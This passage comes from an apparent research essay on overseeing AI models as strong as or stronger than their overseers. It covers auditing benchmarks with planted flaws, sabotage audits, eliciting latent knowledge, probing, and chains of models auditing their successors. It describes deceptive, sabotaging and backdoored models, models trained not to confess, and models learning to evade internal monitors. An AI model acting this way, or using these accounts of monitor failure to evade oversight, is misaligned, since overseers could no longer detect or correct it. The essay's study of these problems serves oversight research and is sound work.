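Dividing the first column by the second gives about 1.8 for the original and 1.7 for the replacement. A finding from the stronger model is therefore no better as evidence of a fault than one from the weaker model. A clean report from the stronger model is somewhat better evidence that there is no fault, because the stronger model misses fewer faults. All four percentages are highly uncertain. The replacement also came from the same vendor as the model that wrote the code, which may have affected what it flagged.

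Changing only the counting rule reversed the result. The stronger model detected more problems but blocked less often, so tests of stronger overseers have to measure detection and blocking separately.

A proper test on language models wouldn't need new methods, because the *AuditBench* subjects and the investigating agent are public. Testing one set of tools takes 896 attempts of 25,000 tokens each, so the investigator writes about 22 million tokens in total. Repeating this with a series of stronger investigators, each on the same token budget, would show how an investigator's strength affects its ability to find these flaws.

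### Evidence in hand

An investigator can also fail to benefit from a good tool, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. They ran each tool on fixed prompts, without an investigator, and had a model judge whether the output pointed to the planted behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help Haiku find the behaviour.

Sometimes Haiku barely used the tool. In two thirds of the attempts where it could make the subject continue raw text, it never did. When it could write the opening of the subject's reply, it often chose words the subject would probably have produced anyway. The helper model in the best prompting tools mostly fixed this by doing the work for Haiku.

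Some tools also distracted Haiku. Summaries of earlier test conversations helped it find a model that defers to users even when they are wrong, in 41 of 64 attempts compared with 17 by chat. But they reduced its success at finding a model with strong views on animal welfare from 60 of 64 attempts to 37. In attempts where it read the summaries, it questioned the subject about a third as often, and it spent half of those attempts testing ideas from them. Steering towards honesty did more damage, because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have.

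In other cases Haiku used the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One subject wrote the expected test answers into its programs and presented the programs as real solutions. The sparse autoencoder revealed a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but Haiku responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. The conversation summaries for another subject plainly described its rising enthusiasm, but Haiku attributed this to sycophancy.

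A more capable investigator should make fewer mistakes of this last kind, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve. Recognising evidence for a behaviour is easier than thinking of the behaviour.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor had two hours to judge the five models from the results. Neither the agent nor the auditor used the models' internals. The auditor identified all five correctly, a result that coin flips would produce one time in 32.

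The agent's own report exposed only one of the saboteurs, although its notes on individual conversations had almost always flagged the sabotage. The average scores didn't reveal the other two either, because all five models misbehaved in minor ways often enough to obscure the serious cases. The human found those two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the worst scores. An overseer that reads a great deal therefore needs a way to keep a single serious finding from getting lost in an average, and greater ability doesn't automatically provide one.

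### Alarms on sound models

Every model tested in *AuditBench* has a planted flaw, and the scoring doesn't penalize wrong guesses, so the success rates don't measure how often Haiku would report a flaw in a model that has none.

The audit of the saboteurs did include harmless models. The human auditor put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. These estimates separated the two groups, but the harmless models still raised some concerns that a real audit would have to follow up.

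Liu and Yang measured false alarms on a larger scale. Astra reported 1,089 problems that a program could check, or about 11 per run, although no model had more than one planted flaw. Under the rules that Liu and Yang had set in advance, 60% of these reports failed. They later found that most of the failed reports described real jumps in the model's output that were too small to count. About 15% of all the checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model.

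False alarms matter more when flaws are rare. If an auditor of models had the same error rates as the stronger code auditor, and one model in a hundred had a hidden aim, then among 10,000 models it would flag 59 of the 100 with a hidden aim and 3,366 of the 9,900 without one. Fewer than 2% of its alarms would be genuine. This would be tolerable if the alarms were easy to check. Liu and Yang could test a reported jump in a small clinical model with a few queries, but nobody has an equally simple test for a hidden aim.

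### Flaws that nobody planted

A planted flaw may be easier to read than one that arises in ordinary training. Researchers usually plant one by training a finished model further on a narrow set of examples. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a finding by Minder and colleagues that such training changes a small, readable part of a model's representations. A flaw that developed gradually, alongside everything else the model learned, might be spread much more widely.

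How a flaw is planted also affects how easily it can be found. The full title of *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) states that the interpretability of such models "strongly depends on training methodology". In *AuditBench*, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% for the hardest, with the same 14 behaviours in both. Sheshadri and colleagues found that, before any training against confession, models that had learned from documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, compared with about 9% for models that had learned from conversations. In the study of clinical biases, among the models with planted gender bias, those that had kept more of their original conversational quality revealed less about the bias. Careful planting may therefore make a flaw harder to find, and nobody knows which method produces flaws most like those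 that arise by accident.

Investigators also usually know that there is something to find. Haiku was instructed to identify the planted behaviour, so it had no reason to stop early and report that nothing was wrong. Astra was given no such hint, but it was asked to list the model's problems.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used unexpected behaviours from ordinary use of language models instead of planted flaws, and tested explanations of those behaviours by editing the prompts. Agents had to predict how each edit would change the model's response. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that read only the transcript. Predicting the effect of an edit differs from finding a hidden aim, and these models weren't concealing anything. Still, the paper is right that it is unclear whether gains measured on planted flaws carry over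 to natural ones.

*AuditBench* originally contained an accidental flaw. A bug in the harsher training against confession had put a user's message where the model's reply belonged in about 11% of the training pairs. As a result, the models sometimes continued past the end of their answer and made up the user's next message. Sheshadri and colleagues discovered this when they had a model search 11,060 records of finished audits for anything unplanned. The made-up messages appeared in 20.3% of the records they sampled. An investigator that reported them during the original audits would have received no credit, because the scoring accepted only the planted behaviour. The researchers then corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

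## What carries over when the supervised model is as strong or stronger

Audits of planted flaws mostly use the same investigator throughout, so they can't show what happens as the gap in ability between overseer and subject closes or reverses. We can reason about this from the four supposed advantages of the easy case, which depend on that gap to very different degrees. These are that the overseer can follow the subject's inferences, has more computation available, can examine the subject in ways the subject can't anticipate, and is assumed to be trustworthy.

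### A diamond on camera

Following the subject's inferences gets hard when the subject knows something the overseer doesn't. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the standard account of this problem. Its example is a vault that holds a diamond. The owner can see the diamond through a camera but can't operate the machinery that protects it, so an AI system does. A predictor in the system takes the video so far and a plan of action, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many plans and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

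A plan can lead to the same good video by keeping the diamond safe, replacing it with a fake, or tampering with the camera. The predictor has to represent any tampering somewhere in its activations, or it couldn't predict the video correctly. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report facts like this.

The obvious approach is to train a reader, which Christiano and colleagues call a reporter. The reporter is a second output attached to the predictor, and it shares all the computation the predictor uses to work out what is going on. People train it on scenes simple enough that they are sure of the answer, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope it will then answer honestly about scenes nobody can judge.

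Two different reporters would score perfectly in this training. A direct translator puts what the predictor represents into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator looks up the diamond's position and answers "in the vault" or "in the robber's pack". A human simulator uses only the video and the plan, works out what a person who saw them would believe, and answers with that. The two agree whenever people judge correctly, but when a plan fools people, the translator reports the theft and the simulator says the diamond is safe. If the labellers make any mistakes, training favours the simulator, because the simulator copies them.

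Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which of the two reporters gradient descent would find. They look for methods that work in the worst case, so the mere possibility that training produces a human simulator counts against a method.

They then invited others to solve the problem. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and 32 prizes, and gives a counterexample to each main family of ideas. In one proposal's example, a robber puts up a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the diamond. If the robber repeats this faster and faster, at some point the screen goes up between two frames and people stop noticing. A human simulator's answer flips at that point, while a direct translator's answer stays much the same because the theft has hardly changed. Training could therefore penalise reporters whose answers change abruptly. The counterexample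 is a predictor that stores its picture of the world as sentences. Inserting "not" changes the activations very little but reverses the meaning, so an honest reporter would have to flip its answer too.

### A labeller who knows more

Whether this failure threatens an overseer depends on whether the overseer or the subject has more information, for the same reason that this mattered when an overseer scored an agent's actions. A reader that matches the labels as closely as it can from the subject's activations gives the labeller's average answer across all the scenes that look the same to the subject. That average is the subject's own belief if the labeller has all the information the subject has, so the reader is a direct translator. If instead the subject has all the labeller's information, the average is the labeller's belief, errors included, and the reader is a human simulator.

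For example, suppose the subject's internals encode that someone has forced a lock and that the diamond survives 30% of such break-ins. A labeller who also knows about the lock, and who then opens the vault and looks, answers "yes" in about 30 of every 100 such scenes. The subject's internals don't distinguish those 30 from the rest, so the reader learns to output 30%. A labeller who has seen only a reassuring video answers "yes" in all 100, and the reader can match those labels perfectly by ignoring the subject's information about the lock.

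When the labeller knows more than the subject, matching the labels is the same as reporting what the subject knows. The labeller can also label difficult scenes, so the reader doesn't have to generalise from easy ones. This is probably the best theoretical argument that the easy case really is easier.

It has a large exception, though. ELK is about facts in the outside world, and Christiano and colleagues deliberately leave out questions about what the AI is trying to do. An overseer may know far more than its subject about diamonds, locks and cameras and still know less about the subject's aims, which puts it in the same position on that question as a labeller who knows less than the AI.

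In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove two theorems about the ignorant labeller. In one of their examples, a model learns to judge whether code is correct from labels by an engineer who can't spot certain subtle faults. The first theorem is that if the labeller makes mistakes during training and the pattern of those mistakes is learnable, every model that scores as well as possible under all conditions simulates the labeller. The second covers a labeller who is always right during training but would be wrong in some situation outside it. If the training method has no preference among equally capable models, it may still produce a model that simulates the labeller.

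That second result rules out certainty but leaves open how likely the bad outcome is, so the word "impossibility" in the title is a little strong. Real training methods are more likely to produce some models than others with the same score, and this bias could favour honest models. The proofs also cover only training that depends on a model's behaviour, and Friedl and colleagues leave feedback based on its internals to future work.

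Even a very capable labeller makes some mistakes, so the second theorem also applies to the easy case. But a model can simulate those mistakes only if it can tell when they occur, and a subject much weaker than its labeller often can't.

At equal strength, each side usually knows something the other doesn't. A reader trained on the overseer's labels can then learn to leave out what only the subject knows. The overseer might find the missing fact by reading the internals directly, and it should understand the fact because it is as able as the subject. A stronger subject, though, may use concepts the overseer lacks. In the worst case that Christiano and colleagues consider, the best model of the world contains nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", so the overseer wouldn't know how to answer questions about them even with a perfect view of that model. They call this ontology mismatch.

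### Easy questions, then hard ones

Researchers can't measure a probe's accuracy on questions that nobody can answer. So they train it only on easy questions, as if people couldn't label the hard ones, and then test it on hard questions whose answers are known.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early version. The researchers trained 96 models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic error when the name was Bob. In the addition task, for instance, a model given Bob's name was trained to call a sum true only if the first digit of the total was one too high. The researchers then trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's, where the model's own answers were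 unreliable.

The best probing method scored an AUROC of 0.79. A probe trained on Bob's wrong answers scored 0.53, and one trained on the right answers to Alice's hard questions scored 0.87. The share of the gap that the method recovered was therefore about

(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 76%

or 75% in the paper, which used unrounded scores. Without the jump in difficulty it was 89%. So a simple probe could often find the right answer inside a model that was giving the wrong one, and it did better on the more capable models. That is encouraging for anyone who has to oversee a strong subject.

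Probes on middle layers tended to track the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked whatever the model was about to output. Two methods that needed no labels did worse when trained on all the questions, including hard ones, than when trained only on easy ones.

Later results are mixed. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple factual statements also worked on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or". *No Answer Needed* (2025) trained probes to predict, from the question alone, whether a model would answer correctly. Outside assessors that saw only the question's text did slightly better than the probes on familiar data and considerably worse on new data. The probes' lead shrank to between 4 and 15 points on a harder, multi-step task.

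The number of steps a task takes is a serious problem for probes. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) gave models statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, which is close to guessing, while a probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82. The activations contained the information, but the probe trained on easy examples had learned the wrong direction. In some early layers, a probe trained on plain statements classified negated ones almost exactly backwards.

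The largest of these models had 9 billion parameters, and the harder statements were also longer, which may explain part of the failure. Still, an overseer of a stronger model needs help mostly on questions that take many steps.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) showed a model two solutions to a maths problem and added that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most unsupervised elicitation methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method sorted them by political leaning instead. The first result is uncomfortably close to the behaviour of a human simulator, because the methods found somebody's belief more easily than the truth.

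However, one of their probes worked better on a larger model. They trained it on an easy set of "larger than" statements and used it to pick out malicious computer commands. It scored 0.87 on a model with 70 billion parameters and 0.67 on one with 8 billion. Along with the trend in the quirky models, this suggests that stronger models may represent truth in a way that is easier to find. But two models are weak evidence of a trend, and no technique in the study was reliable across all its challenges. Canavan and colleagues also warn that failures could go unnoticed in real use, since these methods are most valuable where there are no correct labels to check them against.

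Some methods use no labeller, so there is none for the model to simulate. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) applied one such method, which doesn't read internals, to guessing which of two blog posts a man had written. Human labels for this task were right only 60% of the time. The same method did no better than chance when the "right" answer was an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun. An overseer can use it to draw out a concept that is already natural to the model, but not to specify an unusual one.

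All these experiments provide limited evidence about strong subjects. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that earlier test models reveal withheld knowledge too easily. If a few rounds of ordinary prompting get the answer out, success with a more sophisticated technique is little evidence that it would work on a more capable model that is better at withholding information.

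In weak-to-strong generalization, a weak model teaches a strong one. A strong model that copied its teacher's errors would be much like a human simulator, but nobody reads the strong model's internals, so the results can't show whether a weak overseer would understand them.

### Whether checking stays cheaper than producing

An overseer that is only as able as its subject can still use more computation, because developers can give it more time or run more copies of it. If checking an action takes k times as much compute as producing it, and the overseer checks a fraction f of all actions, oversight increases the compute needed to run the subject by a fraction f × k. With k = 10 and f = 1/100, that is an extra 10%. This percentage is the same for weak and strong subjects as long as k stays the same.

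Christiano and colleagues give a reason to expect k to grow. A predictor gets its knowledge from gradient descent, while people and their AI assistants get theirs by forming hypotheses, running experiments and weighing arguments. The two processes need not reach the same knowledge with the same resources. Their example is a future version of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A model that could explain why a protein folds as it does might take far more computation to train than one that only predicts the shape. An overseer that had to rediscover everything its subject had learned could then need many times the subject's resources, and developers under competitive pressure would probably go without it.

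An overseer that can read a model's internals doesn't have to rediscover what the model knows. Christiano and colleagues compare it to people who receive the source code of a simulation that contains their own world. Working out the rules from inside might have taken them tens of thousands of years, but if they could read the code and watch it run, they might match its parts to familiar objects in a few years, because the right match would be obvious once someone found it. The comparison relies on an intuition that recognising an answer is easier than finding one. The researchers don't think this intuition is enough, and they want a procedure for telling that a match is correct, which they don't have.

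Researchers can also construct cases where inspecting a model is harder than starting again. One group of prize proposals tried to catch a human simulator by looking inside the reporter for a model of human beliefs. The Alignment Research Center answered that a reporter could contain an obfuscated simulator, and that undoing the obfuscation could be much harder than learning to predict people from scratch. Like the backdoors described earlier, this example shows that the problem could happen, but not whether ordinary training would produce it.

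Checking step-by-step reasoning probably still takes less work than producing it, but this may not be true of learned intuitions, even when the overseer is much stronger. The effort of checking therefore seems to depend more on the kind of knowledge than on which model is more capable, at least until the supervised model's steps involve ideas that the overseer can't follow.

### A hundred ways to tamper

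Another of Christiano and colleagues' examples helps show what an overseer gains from being hard to anticipate. Given enough time, a person who wants to tamper with the vault's camera could think of a hundred software vulnerabilities. After some thought, they come up with numbers 7, 9 and 42, and build a plan around number 9. An equally clever observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that any of them was used, and concludes that nobody has touched the camera.

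If both think of three of the hundred vulnerabilities at random, the observer's three include number 9 only 3% of the time. The observer is as able as the tamperer, but has to guess which idea the tamperer had. An observer with about 33 times as long to think could make up for this by going through all of them. Access to internals can also make up for it, because a subject that uses vulnerability 9 has to represent it somewhere, and an equally able overseer would recognise it.

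Neither remedy is dependable against a stronger subject, which might exploit a physical effect in the camera's memory chips that isn't on the observer's list. The observer could check all hundred items and find nothing, or could see the relevant part of the subject's computation without realising that it describes an attack.

That tamperer outthinks the observer, but a subject can also learn to evade examination without planning to. *RL-Obfuscation* (2025) found that models trained against an internal monitor can learn to escape it. Weakness is probably little protection once training rewards evasion, as with the *AuditBench* models that learned not to confess, because training can find a way around the monitor without the subject understanding it. Developers can limit the pressure somewhat by keeping some of their monitors out of training.

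Alignment researchers disagree about whether an overseer can detect deception once a model has learned it. In one forum exchange, a researcher argued that it is already too late if an overseer has to judge whether a finished model is deceptive, so the overseer must steer training away from deception from the start. Another replied that this is probably false unless the model is much smarter than the overseer, because an overseer trained specifically to detect deception would become very good at it. Neither offered experimental evidence. If the reply is right, an overseer can still hope to detect deception in a model as strong as itself or slightly stronger, but not in one that is much stronger.

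### Trust when the overseer is a copy

When the subject is as strong as any available model, the most convenient overseer is a copy of it. No second model has to be trained from scratch, and the copy shares the weights that produced the behaviour. The observer in the weights of Qwen3.6-27B showed the benefit of this familiarity. *Split Personality Training* (2026) found a similar result for a model that reports on itself through a second persona, which was 93.9% accurate on familiar topics, compared with 88.2% for probes.

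Shared weights give an overseer access to the subject's information, but they don't ensure that the overseer reports it honestly. The reporter in the diamond example uses the predictor's own computation and can still learn to answer as a person would. A copy may also share the subject's hidden aims, as the Qwen observer might, unless developers saved the copy before those aims emerged.

Even a well-meaning copy adds less as an overseer than it seems to. Mallen and colleagues point out that a method can be useful without being more accurate than existing sources of information, as long as it makes different errors. If two overseers independently miss 20% of flaws each, both will miss only 4%. If they share weights and miss the same flaws, adding the second leaves the figure at 20%.

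When the supervised model is the stronger of the two, the overseer is easier to trust, because a weak overseer is less able to mislead people. This is the one advantage that can grow as the others shrink, and it is why developers often think of a trusted weak model as the natural check on an untrusted strong one. But a weak overseer may understand too little to be useful. Amplification is meant to make up for this, and some of the prize-winning ELK proposals train a sequence of reporters instead of just one.

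### Which results carry over

In the table, a result carries over if it should also hold when the supervised model is at least as strong as its overseer. The table has no row for trust in the overseer because none of the experiments tested it.

| Result | Direction of the asymmetry | Advantage it relied on | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An overseer with all the subject's evidence can reward its best effort | Overseer knows more | Following inferences | Partly: strength doesn't matter if internals supply the evidence |
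| Obfuscated programs and keyed backdoors defeat every efficient reader | Overseer may be far stronger | None: they defeat all of them | Carries over |
| Researchers can't explain most of a 432-parameter network | Overseer far stronger | Following inferences, which wasn't enough | Carries over |
| Claude picked out the sycophantic copy of a very small model | Overseer far stronger | Following inferences and computation | Untested |
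| Astra found the planted flaw in 23 of 24 small clinical models | Overseer far stronger | Following inferences and computation | Untested |
| Larger readers recovered somewhat more from an 8-billion-parameter model | Readers from much smaller to nearly twice the size | Following inferences | Partly: small readers still recovered a good deal |
| An observer in the subject's weights beat a much larger model that saw only transcripts | Equal | None: it relied on familiarity | Partly: nobody has tried it on hidden aims |
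| Prompts from a helper model raised success in *AuditBench* from 35.5% to 58.0% | Not measured | Computation | Untested |
| A reader learns the labeller's belief when the labeller knows less (Christiano and colleagues; Friedl and colleagues) | Subject knows more | None: following inferences has failed | Carries over as a risk |
| Probes trained on easy questions found 75% of the gap on hard ones (Mallen and colleagues) | Labeller knows less, by design | None | Partly: it broke down with more steps (Poulis and colleagues) and with distractions (Canavan and colleagues) |
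| Models under pressure from an internal monitor learned to escape it (*RL-Obfuscation*) | None needed | None: being hard to anticipate didn't help | Carries over |

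## How a chain of models auditing their successors is meant to work

An auditing chain, in which each model audits its successor once it has earned trust itself, can follow either of two quite different designs.

A developer who says that the old model will check the new one could mean either of two arrangements. In what this section calls an amplified chain, developers first strengthen the trusted model with more time, more copies and better tools, until it is more capable than the successor it has to audit. Every audit is then supposed to be an instance of the easy case. In a direct chain, the trusted model audits a stronger successor without this strengthening. Every audit is then a small version of the hard case, which developers hope will be manageable if the gap in ability is small enough.

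### ALBA

Christiano's 2016 proposal, ALBA, describes an amplified chain. A person trains a first, weak agent by scoring its actions. Many copies of that agent then work together, with more time than one copy would get, and this slower but more capable group scores the actions of a second agent. The second agent learns to do what the group does, but faster. Copies of the second agent then work together in the same way to train a third.

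The amplified predecessor therefore oversees the new agent throughout training, which still requires a solution to the informed oversight problem. Trust in the predecessor extends to the new agent only if amplification does not turn a well-meaning agent into a badly behaved group, the scores reward what people want, and the new agent keeps behaving well in situations unlike its training.

The first condition is hard to state because "aligned" may not mean the same thing for a much more capable agent. Christiano himself asked whether people can define good behaviour for the kinds of agents that amplification can't reach.

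### Situations that nobody can build

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, developed the inspection part of such a chain in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). He worked on the problem at OpenAI with guidance from Christiano, and wanted a guarantee that a model never behaves unacceptably. By this definition, a model may make honest mistakes or do nothing useful, but it may not deceive people.

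Testing gives only a weak guarantee. Suppose developers start with no idea how often a model misbehaves, treating every rate as equally likely, and then watch it behave acceptably n times. The probability of at least one failure in the next m uses is

m / (n + m + 1)

After a million good results, the formula gives about 50% for the next million uses. It also assumes that later inputs resemble the tested ones, and a deceptive model would look for differences between them.

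Hubinger's example, which comes from Christiano, uses RSA-2048, a huge number that is known to be the product of two primes, although nobody has found them. A model could behave well until it sees those two primes. No tester can write that input, but somebody may publish the primes one day. So the adversary, the part of the system that looks for failures, is allowed to *describe* a situation instead of producing it. For each description α, an overseer estimates how likely the situation is and how likely the model is to misbehave in it. The worst description gives the estimate

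P(misbehaviour) ≈ max over α of P(α) × P(misbehaviour | α)

If the overseer gives the primes a 1% chance of turning up in use, and thinks the model would misbehave 90% of the time when they did, it estimates a 0.9% chance of misbehavior. Training then reduces this estimate along with the model's ordinary errors. The overseer has to work out the 90% figure from the model's internals, because it doesn't have the primes and so can't run the model on them.

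The overseer here is an amplified version of the model itself, which creates what Hubinger calls the recursion problem. If the model has gone bad, its amplified version may have gone bad too. One remedy is to use an older version that people already trust. Suppose a model needs at least k training steps before it can deceive an amplified copy of the version it started from. Within those k steps, the older version can search the saved checkpoints for the point where unacceptable behaviour first appeared, and developers can retrain from just before it. Halving the range each time, the overseer needs about ten inspections to search a thousand checkpoints, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. (This works only if the behaviour stays visible once it has appeared.)

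The model may become unacceptable well before step k, the point at which it has learned to fool the previous trusted version. That does no harm as long as the overseer can still detect the problem. Trust passes from each version to the next if every check happens before step k, but the design doesn't say how to measure k.

A trustworthy overseer must also be capable of overseeing the model, which Hubinger treats separately as the oversight problem. The overseer has to know more about the model than the model knows about itself, which is demanding because the questions that matter are mostly about the model's own internal structure. Hubinger's overseer also starts out uncertain and approves a model only when it understands the model well enough that it would have noticed a problem. This caution makes it harder for a bad model to be approved, but the chain stops unless developers can find a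 competitive model that is both acceptable and able to *demonstrate* that it is. Hubinger thought this condition was the most critical.

### Checking at intervals or training against the check

A year later, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compared several ways to combine amplification with oversight of internals. It defines the amplified model, Amp(M), as a person who answers a question with help from the model M. In the simplest combination, the next model learns to imitate Amp(M).

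Ability could build up over successive rounds even if the overseer asks the current model at most ten sub-questions in each, because each answer contains more work than in the round before. Suppose the first model imitates the overseer working alone, and count that as one unit of work. The first amplified answer combines the overseer's own work with ten answers from this model, for a total of 11 units. The next model learns to give such answers directly, so the second amplified answer contains 1 + 10 × 11 = 111 units, and the third contains 1,111.

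In all the combinations below, the amplified model inspects the new one.

| What the new model learns to do | When the overseer inspects it | What could stop trust from passing on |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the amplified model | At intervals, whenever the target of imitation changes | The model turns deceptive between inspections and hides it |
| Imitate the amplified model | Throughout, with the verdict as part of the training signal | The model learns internals that pass the check without being safe |
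| Win the amplified model's approval | Throughout | Training rewards fooling the overseer, perhaps by hiding facts from it |
| Score well with a reward model built from the amplified model's feedback | Throughout, and the overseer inspects the reward model too | A reward for longer-term results may rule out the simplest safety check |
| Imitate the amplified model while also earning a reward in some environment | Throughout | The reward may favour behaviour that is harder to understand than imitation |

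The "simplest safety check" is for myopia. A myopic model chooses each output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what the amplified model would say, and ignores the output's later consequences. Hubinger hoped that an overseer could verify myopia more easily than it could search for deception directly, and that a model that passed would have no reason to deceive anyone.

The first two rows of the table differ only in timing, and it is hard to say which is better. Inspection at intervals may come too late, after the model has had time to disguise its reasoning. Inspection throughout training could steer the model away from deception before it starts, but it also puts pressure on the model to pass inspection. The second danger looks more concrete because models in experiments have learned to escape internal monitors, although those monitors were much less capable than the overseer Hubinger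 had in mind.

The overseer's advantage is also smaller than "easy case" suggests, because a model that imitates Amp(M) perfectly is as capable as Amp(M), the system that inspects it. Inspecting the model whenever its target changes guarantees that the overseer is at least as capable as anything the model was trained to imitate. But Hubinger points out that the model may become more capable than those targets by finding a more compact way to do the same work, and it has to do this for the method to be efficient enough to compete. Even a more capable overseer could miss deception if hiding it turns out to be easier than finding it. Developers could respond by amplifying the overseer more than the training target, for instance by allowing it a hundred sub-questions instead of ten.

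One of the 11 proposals fits neither kind of chain. In it, two copies of a model debate in front of a human judge, and each may inspect the internals of an earlier version of the other and present what it finds. The inspecting and inspected models are about equally strong. The debaters would seem to need examples of deceptive models to learn to catch deception this way, and developers would have to create those models. Either kind of chain has the same difficulty if it trains its auditors on real deception.

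### Does amplification help with reading internals?

An amplified chain relies on more time, copies and tools making a model better at reading internals, not just at answering questions.

This is plausible for work that divides into separate pieces. Copies can test thousands of guesses about a model in parallel, and pooling many investigators did raise the success rate in Anthropic's auditing game. Hubinger notes that imitating an amplified model stays competitive as long as a person can always break a hard task into easier ones, but might fail if the task needs insight that no set of smaller steps can reproduce. Interpreting a network may partly require such insight. For example, giving each hidden value in the 432-parameter network described earlier to a different copy wouldn't obviously help, because most of the values make little sense alone.

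*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) contains some indirect evidence. Agents had to work out what developers had trained into each of 33 fine-tuned models. Some could only question the model and its original version, while others also received a readout of how the model's activations had changed.

| What the agent had | Broad aim of the training identified |
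|---|---|
| Up to 50 questions, no readout | 39% |
| The readout, no questions | 82% |
| The readout and up to 5 questions | 91% |

Asking more questions improved the agents' grades, but fifty questions without the readout helped far less than the readout with no questions. Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, another strong model of the time, made no clear difference. The two models are close in ability, so this is weak evidence about a much larger gap, and extra questions are only one form of amplification. Still, the experiment suggests that amplification helps most when it includes a good instrument. If nobody has invented that instrument, the amplified model must invent it, and running more copies of the model may not solve that research problem.

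The Alignment Research Center has a more general doubt about whether giving labellers AI assistants would defeat the human simulator, the reporter that answers as its labellers would, as some people hoped. The Center says its worst case already includes such help, because the "human" in human simulator stands for the end point of a process in which AI helps people train another AI, which helps them train another, and so on. If that whole process misses some form of tampering, a reporter can learn to miss it too.

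A related proposal is to train a reporter on judgements from a series of increasingly careful evaluators, H(1) through H(N), in the hope that it will go on to learn the truth. The reporter could instead learn to predict H(M), a better evaluator beyond the end of the series who still misses things. The Center admits that the strongest evaluators might be right about everything, or might be too complicated for a reporter to imitate, but it wants an argument for one of these possibilities before relying on it.

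Amplification could also damage the trust it is supposed to extend. One of the hard cases in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* is a model that isn't deceptive now but would become so if it had more time to think or knew more about its situation. An amplified chain gives its trusted model more time and information at every step. Auditing only the ordinary model would not settle how the amplified version behaves, so the audit has to cover both.

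### A reporter that grows with the predictor

In a direct chain nobody strengthens the overseer, so trust has to be maintained at each step up in ability. Several winners of the Center's 2022 prize for eliciting latent knowledge (Derek Shiller, Beth Barnes with Nate Thomas, and Oam Patel) proposed a way to maintain it with reporters, the readers that answer questions about what a predictor knows.

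In the Alignment Research Center's summary, developers train a series of gradually more complex predictors M₁, M₂, …, M_N, each with its own reporter R₁, R₂, …, R_N. They require each change from R_k to R_{k+1} to be simple, even if the last reporter is not. The first predictor is so basic that honest translation may well be the easiest way to answer questions about it. After that, adjusting an honest reporter to a slightly better predictor should be a simpler change than replacing it with a human simulator.

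Suppose, for illustration, that each honest adjustment to the reporter adds 20 units of complexity, while a switch to the human simulator adds 200. After 40 steps, the honest reporter has accumulated 800 units. If developers had trained a reporter for the last predictor from scratch, the simulator would have been much simpler. In the chain, though, training only compares 20 units with 200 at each step, so it favors the honest adjustment every time. Many machine-learning researchers similarly hope that in ordinary training, a model that is honest early on will stay honest because doing so takes only small updates.

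The Center's counterexample is a predictor that switches to a new method of prediction. The example is set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the state of their neighbours. One predictor might track every cell, while another might track gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, and work out where they will collide. There may be no method halfway between these two. But a predictor can move smoothly from one to the other by running both and averaging the results, with the glider method counting for only 1% at first.

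The predictions hardly change at that point, but the honest reporter now needs a complete translator for gliders. If that translator takes 500 units, training adds the 200-unit simulator instead, and only for the new method. The resulting reporter is honest about whatever the predictor stores as cells, but tells people what they would believe about whatever the predictor stores as gliders. As the predictor relies more on gliders, more answers come from the dishonest part of the reporter.

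The predictor might have its own way to convert gliders into cells, for example to simulate an important region in more detail, and an honest reporter could use it too. The Center answers that the predictor might gain more by using the same resources to improve the glider method.

The counterexample exposes a weakness in the usual argument for direct chains, that the steps can be small, though it doesn't show how often the proposal would fail. Developers can measure how much better a successor performs and keep that difference small. But the reporter depends on how differently the successor represents the world, and developers have no comparable measure of that.

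### Reading only what changed

An overseer in either design would have less to do if it could accept the predecessor without checking it and inspect only how the successor differs. Researchers call this comparison model diffing, and it has worked well in some settings.

The readout in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* came from a very simple comparison. The experimenters ran the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 passages of ordinary text and subtracted one set of middle-layer activations from the other:

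δ = h_after − h_before

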